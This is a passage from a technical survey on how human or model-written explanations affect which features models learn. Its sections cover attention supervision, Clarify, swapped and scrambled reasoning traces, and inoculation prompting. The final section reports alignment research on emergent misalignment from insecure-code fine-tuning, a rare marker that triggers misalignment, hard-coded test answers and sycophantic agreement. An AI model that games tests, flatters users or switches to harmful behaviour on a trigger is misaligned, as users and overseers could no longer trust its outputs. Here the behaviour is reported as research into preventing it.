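A program can extract the marks from explanations that people have already written. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did this with e-SNLI and used the marks to supervise attention in the language model BERT. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the representation from which the model predicts the label.

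In one problem, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The explanation of the label, contradiction, is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". The program looks for words of the explanation that also occur in the problem, leaving out very common words such as "a". It finds "dog" and "swims" in the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. If each counts as one unit of text, each gets a target dᵢ of 1/4 and every other word gets 0. The loss is

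L = L_NLI + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²,

where aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to word i, a head being one of several parallel sets of attention weights, and H is the number of supervised heads. A head that puts 40% of its attention on a full stop adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the inner sum for that mistake alone.

The conversion preserves only which words the two texts share. "A dog can be sleeping while he swims" would produce the same targets, although it means the opposite. The label partly makes up for this loss because it still marks the sentences as contradictory, but the model has to learn from the labels how "swims" and "sleeping" are related.

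The best version also used the words that annotators had marked directly, and it supervised three of the twelve heads in BERT's last layer. The results are averages over 25 training runs on the full dataset of about 550,000 problems.

| Test | BERT | With supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI hypothesis-only failures | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 72.28% | 73.19% |
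| HANS | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% |

MultiNLI is a similar dataset with text from other sources. The gains on the first three tests are small but statistically significant. The gain on HANS isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the 58% accuracy there is close to the 50% that guessing would give, so BERT still relied heavily on word overlap. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 89.50%, below the score without any supervision, so the improvement depended on which words the explanations contained.

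A plausible reason for the gain on the hypothesis-only failures is that BERT had been underusing the premise. In the last layer, the premise and the marker after it received only 23% of the attention. Supervising all twelve heads raised that share to 51%, leaving less for cues in the hypothesis such as "sleeping".

### From one phrase to a changed loss

Attention supervision needs an explanation for each example, but in *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) a single phrase can cover a whole class of images. Users describe the mistakes of a trained model, such as one that should tell squares from ovals but relies on colour. The user sees the squares the model classified correctly, which are blue, next to those it got wrong, which are red. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it" with "red".

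A program then compares every square in the training set with the word "red" using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that scores how well an image and a text match. Squares with a score above a threshold go into one set, D₁, and the rest go into another, D₂. The usual loss is an average over all examples. Clarify replaces it with

L = max(L(D₁), L(D₂)),

the larger of the average losses on the two sets. To see the effect, suppose that 90 of 100 squares are blue and 10 are red, and compare two models with invented losses.

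| Model | Loss on blue squares | Loss on red squares | Usual average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on colour | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Relies on shape | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The usual loss slightly favours the model that relies on colour, because that model rarely makes mistakes, but the changed loss strongly favours the one that relies on shape. The same method would handle a complaint that a model relies on the red background of some photographs, with "red background" as the phrase. If the user wrote "blue" instead of "red", the two sets would swap, so the method works whether the phrase names the cue or its absence.

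But the method needs some red squares in the training data. If every square were blue, there would be nothing to give more weight to. Clarify makes it easy to find the few examples that break the correlation, but it can't replace them. A gradient penalty works without such examples, as the toy example with x₁ = x₂ showed, but it requires someone to mark the feature in each input.

Lee and colleagues had 26 non-experts use the system on two datasets, and they spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. The measure is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as landbirds in front of water. For comparison, the last column shows a method that needs a label for the spurious feature on every training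 image.

| | Labels only | Users' phrases, average | Best user's phrase | Spurious feature labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.4% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Waterbirds, all images | 96.0% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 88.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 31.1% | 83.7% | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| CelebA, all images | 95.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 91.8% |

A good phrase did about as well as thousands of labels. But the averages overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they count only each user's best phrase, chosen by worst-group accuracy, which can't be measured without labelled groups. On CelebA, balancing the two classes raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8% without any phrase. On Waterbirds, the average user's phrase raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points but lowered overall accuracy by 12.

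The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 31 groups of images with consistent errors. For example, a model that recognised sliding doors inside buildings missed every one on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Phrases from an automatic system worked less well. Some just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep, and retraining with them slightly lowered accuracy on the groups they picked out.

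CLIP can misjudge which images match a phrase, particularly in specialised fields such as medical imaging. Clarify at least lets users see such mistakes by showing how a phrase divides the validation images. A user who sees blue squares among the matches can try "crimson" instead. In the counting task, people had no such way to check how RoBERTa-base interpreted "80, 40".

### Features named by a language model

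Two recent methods leave even the naming of features to a program. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, asked a language model to list likely spurious correlations in image classification. It answered with general terms such as "background" and "texture", and then gave specific phrases such as "in the mountains". The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with captions like "a photo of a tench", and attached these phrases to the captions in an additional loss:

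L = L_caption + λ KL(q̃ ‖ q).

For each image, the original model assigns probabilities q̃ to the altered captions of other classes, and the fine-tuned model assigns them probabilities q. The penalty keeps fine-tuning from changing how strongly the model associates an image with a caption about mountains. If CLIP already relied on backgrounds, the penalty doesn't remove that reliance.

Without any training on Waterbirds, the original CLIP model classified 25.9% of the worst group correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning with captions lowered this to 21.5%, while StarFT raised it to 40.2%. A penalty that only ties the fine-tuned model to the original doesn't readily explain this improvement over the original.

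An ablation by Kim and colleagues raises further doubts about the role of the phrases. On four variants of ImageNet, average accuracy was 60.6% with caption fine-tuning alone, 63.8% with the penalty added using random words, and 64.2% with the penalty using the spurious phrases. So 3.2 points of the 3.6-point gain came from staying close to the original model, whatever the words were. The phrases may matter more on Waterbirds, where the background is the known spurious feature, but this comparison didn't include it.

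Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, name the features a model should use. For each class, a language model proposes visible concepts, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A second model finds them in the image, and the program combines the regions into a mask S. Let Φₚ be the relevance of patch p to the classifier's answer, between 0 and 1. With the weights from the paper, the alignment loss is

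L_align = −(0.5/|S|) Σ log Φₚ − (1.2/|S̄|) Σ log(1 − Φₚ),

where the first sum runs over patches inside the mask and the second over S̄, the patches outside it. A further term rewards the model for keeping its own predictions, because aligning relevance alone would badly damage accuracy. Fine-tuning took only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models tend to get wrong, this raised the accuracy of one vision model from 16.1% to 26.1%. Masks around the whole object raised it to 24.1%. The difference suggests a small benefit from naming the parts, but it is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 24.1% for the concept masks too. Across four models, accuracy on ImageNet-A also rose as much for classes left out of fine-tuning as for those included. The models seem to have learned to rely less on surroundings in general,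 and "the bird" may teach that as well as "long beak" does.

Elisha and colleagues also removed parts of the loss. Without the penalty on relevance outside the mask, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the reward for relevance inside it made no difference. On artistic renditions of the same classes, both terms helped. These results indicate that penalising wrong reasons can help, contrary to what Tao and Shokri's results with the 2017 penalty suggest. The 2017 penalty also did better in Elisha and colleagues' study, raising accuracy on rotated objects from 40.3% to 44.8%, although the concept masks reached 52.2%.

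If a language model writes the list, it also determines which features are treated as causal. Elisha and colleagues see an advantage in allowing concepts outside the object, such as water as evidence for a duck. But in Waterbirds, water is the spurious feature, so a program that listed it would reward the same reliance that Clarify's users were trying to remove.

### Editing the example instead

All these methods need someone, or some program, to identify a feature. With counterfactually augmented data, an annotator edits an example just enough to change its label. Lee and colleagues list this among earlier ways to discourage reliance on the wrong features, citing Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019). Two such edits would be enough for the four reviews at the start. The table shows which of the four rules that fitted the original reviews also classify the edited ones correctly.

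| Edited review | New label | Sentiment | Exclamation mark | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was awful! | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Our waiter was kind. | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Only the sentiment rule is consistent with both edits. If every review in a dataset has an edited partner with the same punctuation and the opposite label, each punctuation mark occurs equally often with both labels, even if the annotator never noticed the punctuation. The same is true of any other feature the annotator left unchanged. In the earlier formula, the edits change the likelihood, so nobody has to choose an interpretation I for an explanation.

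Edits can also teach a model things that marks can't express. For example, changing "The differential will not grow" to "The differential will grow" reverses the label, and the pair shows the model what "not" does in that sentence.

However, someone has to edit the examples one by one, while a phrase in Clarify applies to every image in a class. Rewriting a sentence is quick, but changing a waterbird's background to a forest takes image-editing skill. Edits can also introduce new cues. If an annotator turned every favourable review into a complaint by adding "not", that word would become a cue, much like "sleeping" in SNLI.

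## Scrambled, false and irrelevant explanations

Researchers can also alter an explanation without changing its example. Suppose explanations raise a model's accuracy by five points. If the same words in random order raise it as much, the gain did not come from the meaning a person sees in the explanations. If the altered text helps less, the difference measures how much of the gain depended on what the alteration destroyed.

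The table shows an invented explanation for the review "The soup was wonderful!" and its main altered forms.

| Form | Text | What remains of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True | The writer loved the soup. | Everything |
| Scrambled | soup the loved writer the | The words |
| False | The writer hated the soup. | The grammar, the topic and most of the words |
| Swapped | The plot was too slow. | The style, but the text belongs to another review |
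| Placebo | The writer wrote the review. | The form, without a reason for the label |
| Filler | . . . . . | The length |

Several controls are necessary because added text can help a model in three ways. It can state the reason for the label. Its words and format can help even when they no longer express a reason, since "loved" is associated with praise in any word order and a regular pattern is easy to learn. Text before the answer can also give the model more computation to use on the problem, because a language model does about the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word).

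Comparisons between the controls separate these contributions. If A is accuracy,

A(true) − A(none) = [A(true) − A(scrambled)] + [A(scrambled) − A(filler)] + [A(filler) − A(none)].

The first bracket estimates the contribution of meaning that depends on word order, the second that of the words themselves, and the third that of extra computation. Researchers can replace the scrambled explanation with one from another example to test whether the text has to fit its example. They can also put the text after the answer, where it adds no computation because the model has already answered.

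Most of the altered texts still carry information about the causal feature. "Soup the loved writer the" contains "loved", which points to sentiment. "The writer hated the soup" gives a false reason but is still about the causal feature, as is "The plot was too slow".

### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, altered instructions instead of explanations. They wrote more than 30 templates for the text around the two sentences in each natural language inference example.

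| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that ...? |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as ...? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. |
| Null | No added text |

The models ranged in size from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). GPT-3 saw 16 labelled examples in its prompt, and the other models were fine-tuned on 4 to 256. The models learned just as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions. Misleading instructions slowed some models, but the kind that did so varied by model. GPT-3 did significantly better with proper instructions than with no added text, but not significantly better than with irrelevant or misleading text.

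T0++ is an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks written as instructions. When tested without any labelled examples, it was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template. Yet it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". If it had answered the question about grammar, it would have said yes every time, because all the sentences were grammatical, and scored 52.7%.

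The words the models had to answer with mattered more than the instructions. When ALBERT had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the usual meanings. A smaller version of T0++ learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

Most of the models did far worse without any added text, so they evidently did not ignore it. But the experiment tested instructions, and it is weaker evidence about explanations. The labelled examples already showed the models which task to perform, and an instruction gives no reason for any particular label. Webson and Pavlick suggest that the meaning of a prompt might still matter by affecting a model's inductive biases, but their accuracy scores could not show this.

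Newer models still show part of the pattern. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen models of several sizes instructions that conflicted with the usual task. The small models often ignored the instructions, so they still scored well against the usual labels. Larger models generally followed the instructions more often, though not on every task. This suggests another explanation for T0++'s 78%. The model may have fallen back on a familiar task when it got an odd instruction. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that changing only the style of the answer labels, which shouldn't matter, lowered the accuracy of instruction-trained models.

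### Altered explanations in prompts

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested prompts with explanations in models of several sizes, using altered texts matched to the explanations as controls. The true explanations helped more than the controls, but only large models benefited. According to Webson and Pavlick, the same study found that it made no difference to the models whether the instructions described the task. The two studies therefore agree about instructions, and the explanations may have helped because they supplied something the labels did not.

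Results on more recent models are less clear. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swapped explanations between the examples in a prompt. Swaps within the same domain had mixed effects, depending on the dataset and on who or what had written the explanations. Explanations from a different domain consistently lowered accuracy, but the models still got a fair number of answers right. A text on the right topic may provide much of the benefit even when it explains the wrong example. This would be consistent with associated words contributing to the benefit, although a swapped explanation can also contain general knowledge that applies to more than one question.

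Swapping one text for another keeps the prompt at about the same length, while removing the text shortens it. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length as a standard control, which requires one extra run of the model per example. Without this control, researchers cannot tell whether a change inside the model comes from the content of the worked examples or from the longer prompt. On one task, models whose internal representations changed more because of the content also tended to gain more from the examples (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance).

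### Reasoning text before and after the answer

Altered explanations in training can have very different effects depending on where they are placed. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. Their 7-billion-parameter teacher received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. For the question of whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the rationale is that bodybuilders typically have more strength. They then trained three students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, to write the answer and the rationale.

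The table shows the average accuracy of the three students on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give 20% on CommonsenseQA, 25% on OpenbookQA and 50% on QuaRel.

| Text added to the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Rationale before the answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Scrambled rationale before the answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
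| Rationale after the answer | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Scrambled rationale after the answer | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| 15 key words after the answer | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Up to 15 words chosen by people, after the answer | not tested | not tested | 73.4% |
| 15 words similar to the answer, after it | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

Rationales helped most when they came after the answer, where the student did not need to write them at test time. The benefit therefore came from training rather than from extra computation before the answer. Scrambling the rationales made little difference when they came after the answer. The students also did as well with the 15 key words that an attribution method picked out as with the whole rationale, which averaged 36 tokens. For the baseball question, the key words include "bodybuilders", "more", "strength" and "faster".

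Words related to the answer only by similar usage gave almost no benefit. On CommonsenseQA, they account for half a point of the gain, the specific words of the rationale for about four more, and the order of those words for only one. This breakdown is rough because the lists of similar words were shorter than the scrambled rationales, but it indicates that the students needed words connecting the question to the answer and hardly needed those words to form sentences.

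Scrambling the rationale before the answer greatly reduced the students' accuracy, but this does not show that they had been following its logic. On QuaRel, they scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar failure when they replaced many of the words with blanks: the students wrote long runs of blanks, often until they reached the length limit. A student that has to produce disordered text before answering can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the original text was sound.

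*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned a Mistral model with random words in place of explanations. Some versions drew the words from a dictionary, others from the explanations of examples with the same score. Random words gave better results than no explanations, but real explanations were consistently better than random words. The content or structure of the explanations therefore accounted for only part of the benefit.

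### Filler and extra computation

Wadhwa and colleagues isolated the effect of extra computation by putting a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the answer in GPT-2's training data. Accuracy rose until there were about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never reached the level GPT-2 achieved with real rationales.

Whether a model can use such tokens depends on its training and on the task. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes earlier work in which filler helped on algorithmic tasks, but models learned to use it only with dense supervision. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler also made large pretrained models more accurate without such training, on tasks such as solving systems of equations. Longer filler helped more, up to a point. By transplanting the internal states at the filler positions, the researchers found that these states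 held information specific to each problem, even though the visible text was only dots.

*Think Fast* (2026) found that filler, a count from 1 to as much as 1,000, had no overall effect in a set of frontier models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Repeating the question once helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models slightly, but further copies gave no additional benefit. The second copy contained no new information, so an explanation that restates its example might also help simply through repetition. A filler control would not detect this effect, because filler such as dots does not repeat the question.

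### Search traces from the wrong maze

The most extreme test of false text replaces a whole record of problem-solving. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Before each path, the training data contained a trace of A*, a search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell n with the smallest value of

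f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell that is 3 steps from the start, and 2 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has a value of 3 + 6 = 9. The trace lists each cell that the algorithm adds to its plans or finishes exploring. A program can replay the trace and find any step that breaks the rules, which is impossible with reasoning in ordinary prose.

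The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before it came from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. Each group of models trained on 500,000 mazes. Some trained on loop-free mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows how often they found a valid path in four kinds of maze. A depth-first maze has long corridors without loops, and a drunkard's-walk maze resembles a cave.

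| Training mazes | Trace in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better, although they never produced a valid trace. Their advantage on mazes with random walls also appeared in a second training run. When models trained on correct traces from random-wall mazes found a valid path through such a maze, their trace was valid only 81.1% of the time.

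Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, models with a quarter, half or three quarters of their traces swapped found 60% to 65% of the paths, fewer than models whose traces were all correct or all swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

The experiment shows that a trace can help even when it describes the wrong maze, but not why. A swapped trace still has the right format, contains general information about grids, and gives the model thousands of extra tokens. Without a filler control, the experiment can't separate these effects. Swapped traces may also be easier for the model to write. In about 36% of traces from the Wilson model with correct traces, the first error was a malformed step, compared with 10% for the model with swapped traces.

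The result also looks different in a larger, pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with traces written in English.

| Text in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

They regard this as largely consistent with the earlier results, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised the model's accuracy on Wilson mazes far above its initial 1.3%. But training on paths alone raised it just as much. Compared with paths alone, swapped traces did not help on any of these mazes, while correct traces added 21 points on the depth-first ones. Correct traces lowered accuracy on drunkard's-walk mazes, though, so their content was not always useful.

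Similar experiments on arithmetic fall between these extremes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated school maths problems still solved 82% of problems like those in training. Shuffling 10% of certain tokens in the traces hardly affected accuracy, even on unfamiliar problems, but heavier shuffling made the models generalise progressively worse. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning written by a language model can be better training material than reasoning written by people, even if it ends in a wrong answer. The paper's explanation is that such text is closer to what the student model would write anyway. This is a weaker alteration than a swap, because the steps before a wrong answer can still be correct.

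### Whether intermediate tokens are thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue from such results in *Position* that people should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They extend Hase and Bansal's warning against anthropomorphising models to the text a model produces itself.

They argue that because models learn from human writing, an "aha" in the output may imitate what people write at such moments, without any sudden change inside the model. Where a program can check the traces, the validity of a trace often doesn't match the correctness of its answer, and false traces can be as useful in training as true ones. Further training does not necessarily fix this, because it usually rewards only the final answer. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the random-walls model such training, its accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to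 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of a trace is also a poor sign of effort. A model trained on Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, and it often wrote very long traces for them. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they saw the model's reasoning, and recommend checking the answer itself.

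As an alternative, they suggest thinking of the tokens as additions to the prompt. For a task T, an addition a is useful if

P(correct | T + a) > P(correct | T).

This condition does not require that a person can read *a*. They call the idea speculative, and it does not predict which additions will help.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, and deny only that users can rely on it. Their claim does not cover explanations that a model gives after its answer, or messages to external tools, which the tools must be able to interpret. They also do not object to research on how the tokens help the model.

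The best reply is that true text may still be useful even if false text is useful too. A model trained on swapped traces has to find the path without the information in the trace, but a model trained on correct traces may use that information. Swapping traces in the training data does not test whether it does, but a researcher could change a trace while the model is solving a problem and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* therefore concludes only that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

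Several controls also show that content can matter. Real explanations did better than matched controls in the large models tested by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, and better than random words in the fine-tuned Mistral model. Correct traces helped Qwen3-8B on depth-first mazes, but swapped traces did not. A plausible reason is that a large pretrained model can already interpret the text, whereas a small model trained from scratch has to learn what a trace means from the same data it uses to learn the task. But the two maze experiments differ in model size, pretraining, amount of data and trace wording, so they can't establish that size is responsible.

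### Accuracy and the choice of feature

Most of these studies measure only accuracy, which can hide a complete change in the feature a model uses. Suppose that punctuation agrees with sentiment in 90% of a set of test reviews. A model that uses only punctuation scores 90%, and so does a model that ignores punctuation and classifies sentiment correctly 90% of the time. On a deconfounded test, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. If scrambled explanations led to the first model and true explanations to the second, the explanations' content would appear to make no difference on an ordinary test.

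Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, used a more suitable test. They gave models either ordinary examples with spurious cues or adversarial examples without them, and compared the results on both kinds of data. Prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models with 7 to 65 billion parameters were much less sensitive to the cues than fine-tuned RoBERTa models. Weber and colleagues did not alter any explanations, but repeating the test with true, scrambled and swapped explanations in the prompt would show whether the explanations' content affects which feature a model uses.

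Two experiments described earlier come close to such a control. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 sentences that named different features in nearly the same form, and Lampinen, Roy and colleagues did the same with the explanations in their confounded rooms. The models often followed the feature named. The form and length of the text can't account for this, because they hardly varied. The evidence that an explanation's content affects which feature a model follows is therefore stronger than the accuracy studies alone suggest.

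Neither experiment shows that the model needs a whole sentence, since one word such as "shape" might be enough to identify the feature. Scrambling would be a more demanding test for a feature that is necessary but insufficient, such as negation. Scrambling an explanation such as "'not' reverses the meaning of the next adjective" removes much of its content.

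## Training prompts that describe the unwanted feature

Ordinary explanations name the feature a model should use, but in inoculation prompting, trainers tell the model to use the wrong one, during training only. Two groups published the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on a spurious correlation, among other problems. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, studied which wordings work.

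The method is meant for fine-tuning data whose responses show an unwanted pattern along with something worth learning. It has four steps.

1. The trainers write an instruction that asks for the unwanted pattern.
2. They add it to the training prompts and leave the responses as they are.
3. They fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.
4. They use the model without the instruction.

For the four reviews in the first section, the instruction could be "Give reviews that end with an exclamation mark a 1". All four labels are consistent with it. The trainers hope the model will produce the pattern only because the instruction is in the prompt, and will stop when the instruction is removed.

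Clarify's users also described a model's mistakes, but a program used their phrases to change the loss. With a training prompt, the model has to interpret the words itself. The trainers don't need to say what the right answer depends on, which is useful when the fault is easier to describe than the task. But they do need to know about the fault before training starts.

### Reviews that mention ambiance

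Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from the CEBaB dataset on a scale of 0 to 4. Each prompt listed the topics that the review mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. The researchers kept only training reviews that fitted a spurious pattern, in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4 and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2.

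These data are only partly confounded. A model that uses only the topic list can separate high scores from low ones, but it can't distinguish a 3 from a 4. A model that reads the sentiment correctly gets every label right, but so does one that uses the list to choose between high and low and then the text to settle the exact score. The labels therefore can't rule out the second model.

The test data reversed the correlation, so reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower scores than the rest. The researchers calculated accuracy separately for each of the five scores and averaged the results, over at least ten training runs.

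They tried six inoculation prompts, including "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." After training with these prompts and testing without them, the model did much better than both the initial model and a model trained with no instruction. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on data with the spurious correlation instead of data without it. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time.

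Prompts with the same form but the wrong topic (food or shoe size) worked much less well, so adding just any sentence in training would not have been enough. The method also beat all the baselines in a second version of the experiment, in which food was the spurious topic and the prompts contained no topic lists.

The differences among the six prompts are harder to interpret. Stating the correlation worked better than telling the model to give reviews about ambiance a higher score. Referring to ambiance as one of the listed categories worked better than writing "Reviews about ambiance". Spelling out the exact scores for each group made the prompt slightly less effective.

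### Prompts that produce the pattern before training

Wichers and colleagues expected a prompt to work better the more strongly it made the initial model show the unwanted pattern. To test this for ambiance, they gave each prompt to the model before fine-tuning and measured how much more accurate the model was on reviews that matched the training data than on reviews with the reversed correlation. A large difference meant that the prompt had made the model rely on ambiance. They then compared this difference with the model's accuracy after training with the same prompt, and did the equivalent in three other settings.

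| Training responses | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Persuasive but insulting replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Agreement with a user whose arithmetic is always right | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Code that passes one visible test by hard-coding the answer | Mixtral | 0.57 |

The correlations include neutral and unrelated instructions as well as inoculation prompts. A high correlation may therefore mainly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts, and be less useful for choosing among relevant ones. In the arithmetic setting, the measure ruled out prompts that elicited no extra agreement, none of which worked. But three prompts that elicited a lot of agreement didn't work well either. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond"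 in place of "Behave".

On the coding task, none of the prompts made the Qwen 2 base model hard-code an answer before training, yet some still inoculated it well. Wichers and colleagues attribute this to the base model's poor instruction-following. Another possibility is that counting hard-coded answers is too coarse a measure. A prompt could raise the probability of a hard-coded answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which would make that answer much less surprising in training. A test of the initial model might still find none.

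### Placebos and invented names

Tan and colleagues compared prompt wordings for preventing emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code without saying so, may also behave badly in unrelated conversations. They wanted to train on insecure code without this side effect, and tested each prompt below by putting it before every training example.

| Prompt | Content | Reduced misalignment? |
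|---|---|---|
| General | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | Yes |
| Specific | The model writes code for users, and its code often has a subtle error | Yes |
| Placebo | The model writes code for users, who often ask it to | No |
| Trigger | A meaningless marker | No |

The placebo closely matches the specific prompt. Both start by saying that the model writes code and end by saying that it is otherwise helpful and harmless. Only the specific prompt mentions the errors, so it must have worked because of that mention.

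An accurate description of the fault can still be too broad. In another experiment, half of the training examples contained insecure code along with a rare marker. A prompt that called the assistant evil only in the presence of "an unusual token" largely prevented the marker from triggering misalignment at test time. The plain "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, which had worked when all the code was insecure, was much less effective.

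A training prompt doesn't have to describe the unwanted feature if the model has already learned to associate the prompt with it. Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. With "You are Bob" in the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but not Spanish by default, much as it did with "You always speak in Spanish". "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

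In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with an invented tag and a 120-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" context, marked by the tag, and behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the tag in the prompt, and tested it without the tag. It gave harmful answers to 21% of similar questions, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

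The tag alone had no effect, so the benefit must have come from what the model had learned about the tag. This comparison is imperfect because the tag was a single new token for one model and a string of existing tokens for the other. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. An ordinary inoculation prompt, which takes far less work, did better on similar questions and about as well on the broader tests.

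### Explaining the pattern away

Wichers and colleagues suggest that if a prompt already makes the model show the pattern, training no longer has to teach it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, turn this into a formula. Let π₀ be the initial model, C₀ the ordinary context and C_s the context with the instruction added. The effect of the prompt on a response y to an input x is

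A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀).

Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, but one can work out the reward that would lead from the initial model to the training responses. Suppose that training maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial model. If q(y | x) is the probability of the response in the training data, the reward is

r = β log [q(y | x) / π₀(y | x, C₀)],

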